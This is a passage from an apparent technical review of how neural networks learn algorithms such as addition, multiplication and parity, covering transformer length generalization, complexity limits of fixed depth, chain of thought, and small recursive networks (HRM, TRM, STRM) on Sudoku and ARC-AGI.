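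To test whether trained models use these features, the researchers removed the direction in the internal vectors that a probe had used. The table shows how much further accuracy fell than when they removed a random direction.

| Task | Feature removed | Extra fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 16-bit numbers | Carry | 41.2 |
| Adding 32-bit numbers | Carry | 50.4 |
| Adding 64-bit numbers | Carry | 75.1 |
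| Adding 16-bit numbers | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Adding 32-bit numbers | Next bit of the first number | 92.7 |
| Adding 64-bit numbers | Next bit of the first number | 6.4 |
| Multiplying 16-bit numbers | Carry | 20.3 |
| Visiting the points of a graph, nearest first | List of points waiting for a visit | 43.6 |
| Finding the run with the largest sum | Whether the previous number is negative | 4.1 |

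The results for the carry are convincing. Those for the next bit of the first number vary so much that the probe may sometimes have found a copy of the information that the model hardly used. The experiment also used models that had already learned their tasks, so it shows that they rely on the features at the end of training, but it doesn't directly show that early versions of those features caused the later drop. For many quiet features, the probes became less accurate again after the drop, possibly because the models had started storing the same information differently.

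### Where a one-algorithm model fits

In the quantization model, a skill's place on the list depends on the training data. Suppose that addition were the millionth most useful skill for predicting web text, and that a network needed 1,000 examples to learn it. With α = 0.083, those examples would be spread over about 40 billion tokens of text, and the network would also need room for the 999,999 skills ahead of addition. A network trained only on sums would need just 1,000 of them and room for one skill. The rank and the number of examples are invented, but they show how the same algorithm could need an enormous model with one kind of training data and a tiny one with another. On this view, it is unsurprising that a tiny network can learn to add, and larger models mainly learn skills further down the list.

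This would also help answer Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint that the strong scaling hypothesis doesn't predict which abilities will appear. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Their method of grouping tokens is too imprecise to produce such forecasts, but the forecasts could at least be tested and found wrong.

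The argument depends on several assumptions that Michaud and colleagues did not prove. They consider the riskiest to be that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces. In an interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud explained that the weights change smoothly, and that "discrete" means only that a circuit is half working for a small part of the training run. He was unsure whether this was the right way to think about networks at all. The model also assumes that extra parameters only let a network hold more skills, although in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data.

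*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that skills are also unlikely to be independent. The quiet features are a clear example, since knowing the carry hardly helps the model until it can combine the carry with both bits. That makes it hard to decide whether addition is one skill or several, and in large language models it may be many. Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B gradually built up its arithmetic from separate rules of thumb. The quantization model can count each of those rules as a skill, but then the language model doesn't learn to add at any single moment, and it may never learn the exact procedure that a small network can find when it trains only on addition.

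## 2022 to 2025: longer inputs, composition and the limits of fixed depth

A small transformer trained only on addition does not automatically find the exact procedure either. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. After 10,000 examples in ordinary notation, it got slightly over 85% of new sums right, but it could not add numbers longer than those it had seen. Most of the remedies researchers found over the next two years changed how they wrote the problem or how many steps the model could take, rather than its size.

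### Writing the answer backwards

A language model writes from left to right, so in ordinary notation it has to start a sum with the leftmost digit of the answer. That digit can depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1,000. The model must therefore work out every carry before it writes anything. If it writes the units first, each new digit depends only on two input digits and one carry.

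Lee and colleagues reversed the digits of the answers in the training examples and changed nothing else about the task. The same model now went from failing with 1,000 examples to adding perfectly with 4,000. Including the working reduced the number of examples needed further, to 2,000 with brief notes on each column and 1,000 with a full description of every step. However, each full description took 281 tokens, compared with 15 for a reversed sum, so reversing the answer required the fewest training tokens overall.

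They also fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3, training the finished models a little further on 1,000 additions. The table shows the percentage of new sums each model then got right.

| Format of the examples | Ada (smallest) | Curie | Davinci (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 1.4 | 34.0 |
| Reversed answer | 6.3 | 12.3 | 80.9 |
| Brief working | 0.6 | 10.7 | 88.7 |
| Full working | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

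Model size mattered a great deal when the examples didn't show the full working. When they did, size made no difference except on subtraction, where the smallest model scored 81.5% and the largest 99.5%. Lee and colleagues concluded that scale helps a model learn arithmetic but isn't necessary.

Their small model had learned more than a list of sums, since it still added almost perfectly when they removed half of all three-digit numbers from the training data. But when they removed only the digit 5 from the units column, it solved just 66% of sums with a 5 in that column, even though the training data still had many 5s in the other columns. The model seems to have learned partly separate rules for each column, much like a fixed-length adder with three copies of the column rule.

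That would explain why models struggled with lengths they had not been trained on. A model trained on one-digit and three-digit sums could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. Another, trained to write out full working for three digits, dropped a digit from longer numbers, reading 8465 as 846. Even when the researchers supplied every step of the working, it lost a digit while copying out the answer.

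### Finding the matching digits

To add a column, a transformer first has to find the two digits that belong together. In a sum of three-digit numbers, these are four characters apart. In a sum of 30-digit numbers, they are 31 apart, a distance that a model trained only on short sums has never had to use. In many transformers, each position in the input has its own learned vector, and the vectors for later positions stay untrained if no example is long enough to reach them.

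Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, looked for a way to predict which tasks a transformer can extend to longer inputs. They used RASP-L, a small programming language designed to match what a transformer does easily. RASP-L has no loops, and each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training examples are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only at the training lengths.

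The conjecture fitted the first seven tasks the researchers tried. Counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a list with no repeated items all have short programs, and transformers learned to do all four on inputs longer than those in training. A model trained to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect at 100. This required training on varied lengths, and models that saw only one length did not generalize to others at all. The researchers found no short programs for addition, parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s) or copying a list with repeated items, and transformers failed to generalize to longer inputs on these tasks.

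They then put matching letters in front of the digits so that addition did have a short program. With these hints and a reversed answer, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9, and the model can look for the same letter instead of measuring a distance. They tested it on sums such as 381 + 619, where a carry runs through every column. Most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits could then do 50-digit sums of this kind. Models that wrote the answer in the usual order could do so only after the researchers included many more long carries in the training data.

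*How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, a 2024 paper on which tasks transformers can learn, questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. According to the paper, a sufficiently small transformer might find such a program by chance, but a large one with random starting weights mixes many computations together, and training may have trouble picking out the right one. If so, extra size could be a disadvantage on simple algorithms.

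### Adding 200-digit numbers with one layer

In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) put the hint into the position numbers themselves. In 653 + 049, the 6 and the 0 get the same position number, as do the 5 and the 4, and the 3 and the 9. Each digit of the answer also gets its column's number. The numbering starts from a random value in each training example so all the position vectors get trained.

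Their basic model had a single layer, and its dimensions imply about 4.3 million parameters. Trained on sums of up to 30 digits, it typically got more than 95% of 200-digit sums completely right. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135-digit sums. A similar one-layer model trained on up to 160 digits did well on 500-digit sums. Lee and colleagues had known of one earlier transformer result on longer sums, which required more than 100 million parameters.

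Cho and colleagues also proved that one layer can be enough. In their construction, one attention head collects the two digits of the current column. Another works out the carry by looking at the previous column and at the answer digit already written there. For example, if that column contains 5 and 4 but the answer digit is 0, the total must have been 10, so there is a carry. The model never has to store the carry, because it can recover it from the answer. The longest numbers that the construction can add have

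2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where d is the length of the vectors and the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 37, which is tiny, that is 1,022 digits. In a trained one-layer model, the two attention heads looked at nearly the same digits as in the construction.

Models with one to five layers did about equally well. The typical six-layer model was slightly worse, although the best six-layer runs were nearly perfect. The researchers suspect that larger models more easily learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths. But six layers did better than one when they wrote the numbers in the usual order and without leading zeros, which made the task harder than necessary. Size also helped GPT-3 most when the format made the task harder.

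These gains depend on someone knowing which digits belong together. Reed and de Freitas had similarly made addition much easier for a plain LSTM by lining up the digits. A language model that learns arithmetic from web pages has no such labels, so it has to learn which digits line up as well as how to add them.

### The cost of combining skills

Addition repeats one simple step, but many other algorithms combine several different ones. Dziri and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that transformers handle problems requiring such combinations by matching patterns from their training data, and that they fail when a problem needs a longer chain of intermediate results, or more of them at once, than the training examples did.

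In 2024, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, measured how much learning the parts of a task helps a transformer learn the whole task. In one task, the model receives a list of words in which the last two letters of each word match the first two letters of another. It has to follow these matches from word to word and output the right-hand neighbor of every word it visits. The researchers trained a 150-million-parameter model with the LLaMA architecture on the full task together with simpler ones that covered each part, such as copying a list or following the matches without outputting the neighbors.

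The model learned all the simpler tasks. It needed about a million examples to learn the combination, roughly ten times as many as for all the simpler tasks together. It needed about as many when it trained on the combination alone, so learning the simpler tasks had hardly helped. The researchers found much the same on three other tasks, including multiplication, for which the simpler tasks were multiplying by a single digit and adding.

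Thomm and colleagues improved a 28-million-parameter model by adding two training targets partway through its layers: the neighbor that belonged next in the answer, and the word on the trail to the left of that neighbor. This model learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the 150-million-parameter model trained on the same number got nothing right. They also wrote a simple search program with 121 adjustable settings, gave it the parts as ready-made operations, and found that it could assemble them correctly from one example. Combining the parts is therefore not complicated, but it is difficult to get gradient descent to reuse what the network has learned.

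Learning one task sometimes improves a model's accuracy on another. When Lee and colleagues trained their small model on five kinds of arithmetic at once, its accuracy on two-digit multiplication rose from 4.6% to 14.3%, but its accuracy on subtraction fell from 80.0% to 72.8%.

### Why multiplication is harder

Multiplication combines many more digits than addition does. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. The total for column k is then

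s(k) = a(0)b(k) + a(1)b(k−1) + … + a(k)b(0) + carry from column k − 1

and the model writes the last digit of s(k) and carries the rest. For 47 × 36, the units column is 7 × 6 = 42, so the model writes 2 and carries 4. The next column is 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 49, which gives a 9 and another carry of 4. The last is 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, and the answer is 1,692. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column has four products from digits spread across both numbers, plus everything carried from the columns before. The LSTM that Zaremba and Sutskever trained in 2014 also tended to get the ends of a product right and the middle wrong.

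*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares ordinary training with implicit chain of thought, in which the model first learns with the intermediate steps written out, and training gradually removes them until it answers directly. A model trained this way could multiply, and internally it combined the distant digits that each column needs. Under ordinary training, a transformer settled on a poorer solution without these connections. Adding a training target for the running total s(k) was enough for the model to learn multiplication. Like the written steps, this target helped training find a solution that the network could already represent.

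*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) offers a rival explanation: the digits are far apart only because a transformer reads them in a single line. If the products of all pairs of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and a network that repeats a local rule needs just 321 parameters. This is good evidence that multiplication itself doesn't require a large model. It is weaker evidence about what a network can discover, because the grid already contains much of the method, as it did in the Neural GPU.

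### Running out of layers

Cho and colleagues did find that more depth solved the problem in one case, when they trained models to multiply a long number by a two-digit one. Models with one layer could not fit even the training examples, but models with two or more layers learned the task and could also multiply longer numbers than they had seen in training.

Each layer of a transformer updates all positions at once, using the results of the layer below. A model with 12 layers can therefore do only 12 rounds of work in a row before it produces a token, however long the input is. Suppose five cups change places in 1,000 successive swaps, and the model must say where each cup ends up. Following the swaps one at a time would take 1,000 rounds. Combining neighboring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, would take only ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Doubling the number of swaps adds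 only one round, but with enough swaps, even this method needs more rounds than the model has layers.

Whether some cleverer method could always fit into a fixed number of layers depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, review the main results from complexity theory for transformers that answer directly. If the number of bits per value stays the same however long the input gets, the transformer can recognize only patterns in a class called AC⁰, which a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. Parity is not in this class. The limit arises because averaging over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero when the input is long enough.

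If the number of bits can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, the limit rises to TC⁰, a class that also has gates for majority votes. These gates make counting possible, so parity is no longer ruled out, but tracking the cups is harder. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps, even with very wide layers.

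These statements concern inputs of unlimited length. For any particular length, a deep enough model can solve the task, and in the ideal case each extra layer doubles the number of swaps it can follow. Scaling up therefore helps here, provided it adds layers.

A transformer with the right weights can compute parity, but ordinary training can fail to find those weights. Some early proofs that transformers cannot compute parity assumed a simplified kind of attention that picks out only one position. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one layer of ordinary attention is not enough either. The proof counts how many input bits would change the answer if flipped. For parity, all n bits would, but for a one-layer transformer the average is at most about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that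 computes parity under fairly realistic assumptions. Yet the transformers that Zhou and colleagues trained on parity did no better than chance on strings at least five bits longer than those in training.

### More steps from the same weights

A chain of thought gives a transformer more rounds without adding any parameters. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so writing 100 intermediate tokens means running the whole network 100 more times. For parity, the model can write the running answer after each bit, which only requires combining the previous answer with the next bit of the input. Given 0101, it writes 0110, and the last digit is the answer.

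Kolaitis and Sengupta also summarize how much a chain of thought can add when the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input length.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | At most, problems that take about n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
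| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The two middle rows assume a simplified attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions. To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes down every move of the machine's head and every symbol the machine prints. It adds up the moves to find the head's current position, then looks back for the last symbol written there. The list of tokens serves as the machine's tape, much as the external grid did for the controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained.

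Models still have to learn the extra steps. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on parity with and without written steps. Without them, accuracy dropped to chance on strings slightly longer than those in training. With the steps and ordinary ways of marking position, models worked on strings of up to about 35 bits, and when coupled positions were used with the steps, they were nearly perfect at 100 bits.

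The same combination worked on harder arithmetic, in models with about 63 million parameters. Models trained to add at most ten numbers of at most ten digits typically got at least 90% of sums right with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. Models trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits got over three-quarters of products right with up to 20 digits in one number and 15 in the other. That is well short of exact, but it was the first time transformers had multiplied two numbers that were both longer than those in training.

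Looping also adds steps, by running the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Schwarzschild and colleagues used it on mazes in 2021. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies it to copying, parity and addition. The researchers trained on final answers alone and let the number of loops depend on the problem. Their models handled longer inputs better than the standard methods they compared. A chain of thought usually needs training examples with the steps written out, whereas a looped model can learn its own intermediate states.

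In theory, looping removes the obstacle in the cups problem. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with blank tokens added to the input as working space. They proved that a model of constant size goes beyond the classes available at fixed depth if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length. With enough bits per value, it can solve every problem in NC¹, including the cups. Widening the layers or raising precision beyond the logarithmic level did not change the class of problems these models could solve. Both may still matter in practice, because the theorems do not cover how easily a model learns.

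### Long calculations in current models

Many of the best-known failures come from models that had to answer immediately or were poor at checking their own work. Thomm and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro on the trail of words task with several kinds of prompt, some including worked examples, and neither model ever got a complete answer right. Even when GPT-4 could write and run code, it often failed to find its own mistakes. Before the paper appeared, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 70% on the task when given a description of the method.

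The best models of 2026 routinely produce long chains of thought, and they write and run working programs. A model can multiply numbers thousands of digits long exactly by writing a few lines of code and having the computer do the arithmetic. The model only has to recognize what needs calculating and set it up correctly.

Without tools, the model has to carry out the steps itself, and small error rates compound over many steps. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit products. A model that gets one step in 10,000 wrong will finish without a mistake only 37% of the time, while one that gets one in a million wrong will do so 99% of the time. A larger model may well make fewer errors per step, but it still needs enough steps to do the calculation.

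## 2025 to 2026: tiny recursive networks on puzzles

A small network can take many steps one after another by running the same layers repeatedly, and in 2025 researchers used this to solve puzzles that the reasoning models of the time could not. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 55% of new ones, while DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini, which wrote out their reasoning, solved none. Later that year a network with 5 million parameters solved 87%.

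This test is called Sudoku-Extreme. A fast solver program has to guess and backtrack about 22 times per puzzle on it, compared with less than once per puzzle on a recent set of handmade puzzles. An answer with even one wrong cell counts as wrong.

### Two states and nested loops

HRM consists mainly of two transformers with four layers each. It keeps two working states, z_L and z_H, each with one vector for every cell of the puzzle. If x is the embedded puzzle, the first transformer updates one state and the second updates the other:

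z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

The network updates z_L twice and z_H once, then repeats all three updates. These six updates make up one segment, after which an output layer computes an answer from z_H. Each new segment starts from the final states of the previous one, and the network runs up to 16 segments. Wang and colleagues modeled the two speeds on the brain, with z_H for slow planning and z_L for fast computation.

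During training, the program compares the network's answer with the solution and adjusts the weights after every segment. It does not trace errors back into earlier segments, which greatly reduces memory use. The network therefore learns to improve whatever half-finished state it receives, much as the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues did when they started from partly finished answers. A separate output estimates whether to stop, so that training can move on from puzzles the network has already solved. On Sudoku, training used fewer than two segments on the average puzzle, while in testing the network runs all 16.

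Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two transformers with a single network of two layers. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, still has two states, but their roles are simpler: y holds the current answer and z holds the working from which the network improves it. One round consists of six updates of z and one of y:

z ← f(x + y + z)

y ← f(y + z)

The network uses the same weights for both jobs. The input indicates which job to do, because it includes the puzzle x only for the first. A segment consists of three rounds, for a total of 21 calls to the network.

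The biggest improvement came from changing how training traces errors within a segment. HRM traces them back through only the last two calls, a shortcut that is valid if the states have stopped changing by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that they usually have not. TRM traces errors through all seven calls in the last round, which raised its Sudoku accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. Keeping only one state lowered accuracy to 71.9%.

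Accuracy fell to 79.5% when the network had four layers instead of two, with half as many updates of z to keep the computation similar. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfits because 1,000 puzzles are too few, but has no theory of why looping helps so much. The result is compatible with the scaling laws, since Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models do better when data is ample.

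### Few parameters, much computation

TRM runs its two-layer network 21 times in each of 16 segments, for a total of 336 passes, or 672 layers in sequence. HRM's total is 384 layers. If each pass had its own weights, the Sudoku version of TRM would need about 1.7 billion parameters instead of 5 million. TRM's small size saves memory, but running it still takes as much computation as running a much deeper network.

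Training also takes a lot of computation for only 1,000 puzzles. In a later replication of the Sudoku experiment, each of 65,104 training steps ran one segment on 768 puzzles. That comes to about a billion calls of the network, not counting the work of tracing errors back. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku runs generally took less than 36 hours on one graphics processor, which is little computation by the standards of language models.

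The researchers also made 1,000 shuffled copies of each of the 1,000 training puzzles, using changes that preserve the rules, such as swapping all the 3s with all the 7s. This gave the network about a million puzzles to learn from, and the copies exposed it to symmetries that it would otherwise have had to discover. The test set had 422,786 puzzles, none of them a shuffled copy of a training puzzle.

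Both networks also attempted 30 × 30 mazes and ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019. Each ARC task gives two or three pairs of colored grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid, usually with two attempts. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks that often combine several rules. People can solve all of its tasks without training, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with an ordinary transformer of HRM's size for comparison.

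| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The best version of TRM depended on the type of puzzle. For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced attention with a fixed set of weights connecting the cells of the grid. This works well when every puzzle has the same 81 cells, but it made the network useless on mazes.

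### Where the ARC scores came from

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on tasks that are not available online. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score is lower than the published figure of about 40%, but the hidden tasks may be harder, and a network that had overfitted the public tasks would probably have done much worse. ARC Prize called 32% impressive for such a small model but did not consider 2% meaningful progress.

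The researchers then changed one part of HRM at a time to find the source of its ARC-AGI-1 score. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, it scored within about five points of the original. The outer loop over segments mattered much more. Going from one segment to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from running more segments during training. A network trained with up to 16 segments scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single segment, even when both were limited to one segment in the test.

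The training data included the example pairs from the test tasks, but not the tasks' answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those examples alone, without the 560 other tasks, the model still scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on the full set. HRM had therefore learned most of what it needed by gradient descent on each task's own examples, and had learned rather little about ARC puzzles in general.

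HRM and TRM take as input one grid and an identifier, a learned vector that stands for one shuffled version of one task. They never receive the example pairs and the test grid together, so to solve a new task, they have to train on that task's examples until the identifier and the weights encode the rule.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, confirmed this for a published copy of TRM. It solved 40% of the tasks with the correct identifiers and none with a blank or random identifier. No solver could do better in the second case, because a grid without examples does not show which rule to apply. But the result does show that the trained network cannot work out a new task by looking at its examples, as a person or a language model can.

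The figure of 7 million parameters for TRM leaves out the identifiers. Jolicoeur-Martineau's training set for ARC-AGI-1 had 960 tasks in about 1,000 versions each, and every version had its own vector of 512 trainable numbers, which adds roughly 490 million parameters. Any one puzzle uses only 512 of them, so the network that does the computing is still tiny, but training adjusts a much larger system.

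Voting accounted for another part of the score. TRM solves 1,000 shuffled versions of each test grid, reverses the shuffling and submits the most common answers. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it a single version, accuracy fell from 40% to 29.25%. They also found that its answers were already 38.25% accurate after the first recursion step, so the later steps added little on ARC. Wang and colleagues had noticed the same about HRM and suggested that most ARC solutions need only a few transformations.

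Much smaller networks can use this approach too. ARC Prize (2025) reports that CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights for every puzzle, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. A good score doesn't require TRM's two states either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched TRM's score by training a small transformer that writes the grid one token at a time.

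### Reasoning or guessing

Sudoku is a better test of whether looped networks learn a procedure, because the rule is the same in every puzzle and the later steps clearly help. Wang and colleagues thought HRM's intermediate answers resembled a search that follows one possibility and backs up at a dead end. Ren and Liu (2026) examined the same kind of network more closely in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* and disagreed.

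Ren and Liu first gave HRM puzzles that were almost finished. It sometimes failed with one empty cell, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct answer to the end only about 75% of the time. Someone who knew how to solve hard Sudokus would not make these mistakes. But HRM had trained only on hard puzzles, and when Ren and Liu added versions with more cells filled in, the failures disappeared. Accuracy on hard puzzles also rose, from 54.5% to 59.9%. The failures therefore came from the choice of training examples, and the network was large enough to do better.

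The way HRM reached its answers is harder to explain away. Its average error over many puzzles fell smoothly from one segment to the next, but on a single hard puzzle the error usually stayed level for many segments and then dropped to zero at once, or never dropped. Ren and Liu found that HRM's state often settled near a wrong answer with only a few repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. In the case they mapped, reaching the solution from there meant passing through answers with more repeats. HRM stayed at the wrong answer until it happened to break away, if it ever did.

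If the network gets stuck because of where it starts, more starting points should help. Ren and Liu made nine more versions of each puzzle by renaming the digits, which leaves the problem the same to a person but gives HRM a different input. This raised accuracy from 54.5% to 73.2%. When they instead used ten copies of the network saved at different times in training, accuracy was 64.7%. Combining both methods with the easier training puzzles raised it to 96.9%.

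"Guessing" is a slightly unfair word for what HRM does, since ordinary Sudoku programs also guess. But those programs track their guesses and undo them in order, so they are certain to find the solution eventually. HRM appears closer to a method that keeps adjusting a full grid to reduce its errors, with no systematic way out when every small change adds more. Ren and Liu think it would be premature to say that HRM actually minimizes the number of repeated digits. Still, their account predicted that restarts would help, and the search that Wang and colleagues described would not obviously benefit from renaming the digits.

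### Simpler networks and more attempts

Later work mostly kept the loops and dropped the hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers that reuse their layers with transformers that have separate weights for each layer. The table shows some of the paper's results on ARC-AGI-1, with one attempt per task. It gives parameters and computation as multiples of those of the paper's smallest network.

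| Layers | Vector length | Times the layers run | Parameters | Computation | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 512 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 32 | 512 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 512 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 512 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 40.0 |

Adding layers with their own weights helped. But a four-layer network run eight times did far better than a 32-layer network that had eight times as many parameters and used the same amount of computation. This is the clearest evidence in the puzzle work that reusing weights does more than save memory.

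Gao and colleagues then let neighboring positions exchange information inside each layer and stopped backpropagating errors through the first two of the eight passes. Their final model solved 53.8% of ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% of ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1, its 1,000 candidates included the right answer for 85.1% of the tasks, so it often produced a correct grid but did not choose it.

Choosing an answer is easier in Sudoku, where the network can learn to recognize a finished grid. The Probabilistic TRM, which Jolicoeur-Martineau developed with Amin Sghaier and Ali Parviz in 2026, adds noise to several parallel runs and uses the halting output to select one. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports that this model solved 98.75% of Sudoku-Extreme.

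Glass and colleagues themselves tried to remove one of TRM's two states without the loss of accuracy that Jolicoeur-Martineau had seen. Apart from some rescaling, their network, STRM, has a single update:

s ← (1 − a) s + a f(s + x)

The number a sets how much of the state each call replaces. It ranges from 1, where the old value is replaced completely, down to 1/49, where the value changes slowly. The value of a varies across the 512 entries of each vector, and the network reads its answer only from the slower half. The fast entries can therefore serve as scratch space, and a brief error has little effect on the answer.

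STRM has the same 5 million parameters as TRM and makes the same 21 calls per segment. At its best point in training, it solved 92.1% of the Sudoku test set, compared with 88.3% for a carefully retrained TRM. By the end of training the gap was larger, 91.2% against 77.3%, because TRM had begun to overfit. Without the averaging, STRM solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 55% of new ones. It scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1. Its 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 is hardly different from TRM's 7.8%, since the gap amounts to less than one of the 120 tasks.

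Using more computation after training also improved accuracy. Training used at most 16 segments, but STRM's accuracy rose to 94.8% with 32 segments and 96.7% with 64. At 64 segments, the 5-million-parameter network makes 1,344 passes per puzzle.

Glass and colleagues also found a mistake in the maze data. A maze can have several equally short paths, and the flipped and rotated training copies did not always mark the one the test counted as correct. After they fixed this, TRM solved 94.5% of the mazes at its best, compared with the published 85.3%, which suggests that the training data caused part of the network's apparent limit.

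### Have they learned an algorithm?

The best of these networks do very well on new Sudokus of the size they were trained on, but they fail on some. Glass and colleagues cite a related design that reaches 99.90%, which would still leave about 420 of the 422,786 test puzzles unsolved. A conventional search program solves all of them. A network that solves a new ARC grid has extracted a usable rule from two or three examples, but the networks manage this on fewer than half of the harder tasks that people can solve.

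The test of longer inputs mostly doesn't apply to these networks. The best Sudoku versions have weights for exactly 81 cells, so they can't process a 16 × 16 puzzle. The maze versions accept other sizes in principle, but the researchers trained and tested them only at 30 × 30. The looped networks of Bansal and colleagues had already passed this test on much larger mazes. STRM's gains from extra segments show that it can use more steps than it trained with. This helps on harder puzzles of the same size, but it doesn't show whether STRM can solve larger ones.

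Nobody has yet found a complete mechanism in the weights. Ren and Liu's false solutions explain many failures, but not how the network moves from one grid to a better one. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) applies some of the methods that worked on modular addition, such as switching off or replacing parts of the network's activity. It covers only Sudoku and mazes, because ARC tasks vary too much to give interpretable results.

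These networks have most plausibly learned a good heuristic for improving a partial solution, which is weaker than an algorithm that guarantees the answer. That is still a lot to fit into 5 million parameters, and no one wrote out the steps for them. But the researchers did supply the symmetries of the puzzle, the loops, the signal after every segment and, in the strongest results, the restarts.

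### Large models on the same tasks

The comparison with language models has changed since 2025. The models that scored zero on Sudoku had to solve the puzzles in words, but current models can write a short search program and run it. On ARC-AGI-2, large pretrained models now score far higher than networks trained from scratch.

ARC Prize's contest on the website Kaggle is a good place to compare them, because entries run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a limit of $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24.03%. NVIDIA says its main model has 4 billion parameters and was fine-tuned, and the full system included parts based on TRM.

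In the results of December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% on the private tasks, and three other teams also passed ARC Prize's 85% target. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores but not the size of Chen's model. For another leading entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

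The table sets these entries beside the small networks. The scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so small differences mean little.

| System | Parameters | Pretrained | Score (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | No | 7.8 | Public evaluation set |
| HRM (2025) | 27 million | No | 2 | Hidden set |
| Unnamed 2026 entry | 76 million | No | 35.69 | Public leaderboard |
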